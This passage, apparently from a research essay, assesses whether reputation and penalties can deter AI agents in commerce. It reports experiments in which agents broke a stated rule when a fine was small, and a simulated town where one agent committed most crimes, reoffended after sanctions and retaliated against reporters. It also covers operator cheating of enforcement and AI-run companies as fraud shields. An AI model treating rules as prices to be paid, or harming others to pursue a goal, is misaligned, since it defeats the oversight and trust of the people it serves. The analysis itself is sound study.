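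Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment provides more direct evidence. When the instructions stated the environmental rule as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time if the instructions mentioned no fine, 34% of the time if they described a small, unlikely fine, and every time if they described a large, likely one. The model appears to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. The small fine was $2,400, exactly what the company saved by using the cheapest supplier, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain.

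News of other firms' penalties also raised compliance. When the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time if its instructions added that a similar company had been fined. Gemini's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. Agents can therefore learn from someone else's punishment if the news reaches them, which partly addresses Hu and colleagues' eighth condition. A registry that publishes upheld complaints could supply such news, but it should be careful about advertising small penalties.

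These models only recommended a supplier in a simulated chat, and the company would have paid the fine. The results therefore show that some agents consider their principal's costs, not that they fear for themselves. That may be enough for reputation to work. If a sales agent predicts that a missed delivery would lose the timber company future orders, it may be more careful about what it promises.

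*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) is less encouraging. It used a game in which players contribute to a shared pot and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but AI agents' contributions fell slightly at every model size tested. The agents often punished generous players, so it is hard to tell whether they failed to respond to punishment or failed to aim it well.

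*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied a simulated town where AI agents could punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. In one experiment, victims could report crimes from anywhere. They could prove 92% of their reports when every action was kept in a signed record, and 42% when they had only witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs.

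But one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one hour of game time later, and offenders targeted those who had reported them. Conclusive proof was followed by less crime from the other agents but not from the main offender.

All the agents ran on a Grok model, and the main offender's instructions encouraged conflict. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents in general, but the offender is a good model of a seller whose principal has ordered it to cheat. Punishing the agent won't help if its instructions stay the same, so the penalty has to reach whoever wrote them.

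### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, so it would give an AI agent something of its own to lose. An AI manager holds the A-corp's master key and can give other agents narrower permissions.

Suppose an A-corp sells the oak and has $20,000 in the bank. If it keeps a buyer's deposit without delivering, a court can take the money back, and other buyers will stop ordering. Once the A-corp runs out of money, it can't pay for the computing power its agents run on. A manager that wants to keep selling timber therefore has a reason to deliver, whether or not it can feel fear.

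An agent that runs an A-corp also has to be careful about sharing control. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one that has to book a flight to Istanbul and one that has to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the first runs the A-corp, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not spend the travel budget. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agents, and their A-corps will tend to waste their money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act like single agents with stable goals. That would also make their records more useful for screening.

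This depends on what the manager wants. A manager whose only goal is to sell one shipment of oak doesn't care whether the A-corp survives until next month. Arbel and colleagues note that human owners could withdraw all the money and close an A-corp whose AI had different goals from theirs. An AI manager that expects this has less reason to protect the A-corp's future. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AI systems spend some of the money on their own goals, like a salary.

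### A shield for the owners

The A-corp could also make fraud safer for people. An owner might put in $1,000, let the A-corp collect ten deposits of $2,000, and then pay themselves the $20,000. When the buyers sue for their $20,000, the A-corp has only the original $1,000 left, and limited liability normally protects the rest of the owner's money. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

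Arbel and colleagues answer that existing law wouldn't protect this owner. Courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they gave a company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners who direct the wrongdoing are also liable. Arbel and colleagues think punishing an owner for harm that no human could reasonably have prevented would deter nothing. They also expect limited liability to encourage people to register their agents, but would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

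These answers work better for large frauds than for a missing $2,000, because piercing the veil takes a lawsuit that could cost more than the deposit. A simpler protection would be to stop an A-corp from holding more in deposits than it has set aside to repay them. The owner in the example could not then take any deposit until the A-corp had another $1,000.

The A-corp also matters less for sellers that already have limited liability, like the timber company. If the company put its sales agent in an A-corp, buyers would face two layers of limited liability instead of one, so they should be able to see the timber company's record alongside the A-corp's.

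### What rules in advance can replace

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town also provides evidence for the alternative Hu and colleagues prefer. In 18 runs where the software refused harmful actions before they took effect, it blocked 341 attempted crimes, and none succeeded. The blocking didn't depend on any agent's memory, character or fear.

However, rules set in advance need an honest enforcer. In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which operated the system. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The same cheating failed when every organisation checked a shared record for itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who ran the experiment, helped design the technology behind that record, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

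Rules can also block only what software can recognise. Software can recognise a punch in the simulated town because it is a specific command, but it can't recognise a false promise to deliver oak, which looks like a true one. A payment service could prevent the simplest fraud without relying on reputation by holding the deposit until the haulage firm confirms delivery. That confirmation wouldn't show whether the seller had dried the oak properly. To find out, buyers would need an inspector or the experience of earlier customers.

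Monitoring and configuration binding also require a way to identify each agent, so Hu and colleagues' argument supports changing how IDs are used rather than abandoning them. They are right that a good score can create false confidence. If an attacker tricks a well-rated agent into following malicious instructions, its reputation helps the attacker reach more victims. Limiting how much any agent can collect, whatever its score, would reduce the damage.

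### Which agents reputation can reach

Reputation works best for agents that belong to lasting businesses, because buyers can hurt the business even if the agent is indifferent. It is least effective against people who plan a single fraud, which is also true among humans. The table shows how well reputation can do each of its jobs, assuming that IDs are hard to replace and the records are mostly accurate.

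| Kind of agent | Screening | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a lasting business and rarely changes | Works well for similar deals | Works through the business |
| Belongs to a lasting business but changes often | Works if buyers can see the changes and discount older deals | Works through the business |
| Works at the end of a long chain | Works mainly on the firm the buyer deals with | Weakens with each link |
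| Runs an A-corp with its own money | Works if the A-corp behaves consistently | Plausible if the AI's goals need future income |
| Has no principal | Works if it needs customers and rarely changes | Possible only if it plans ahead and needs future income |
| Serves a principal who plans one fraud | Fails until someone reports the fraud | Fails unless a bond or the law adds a penalty |
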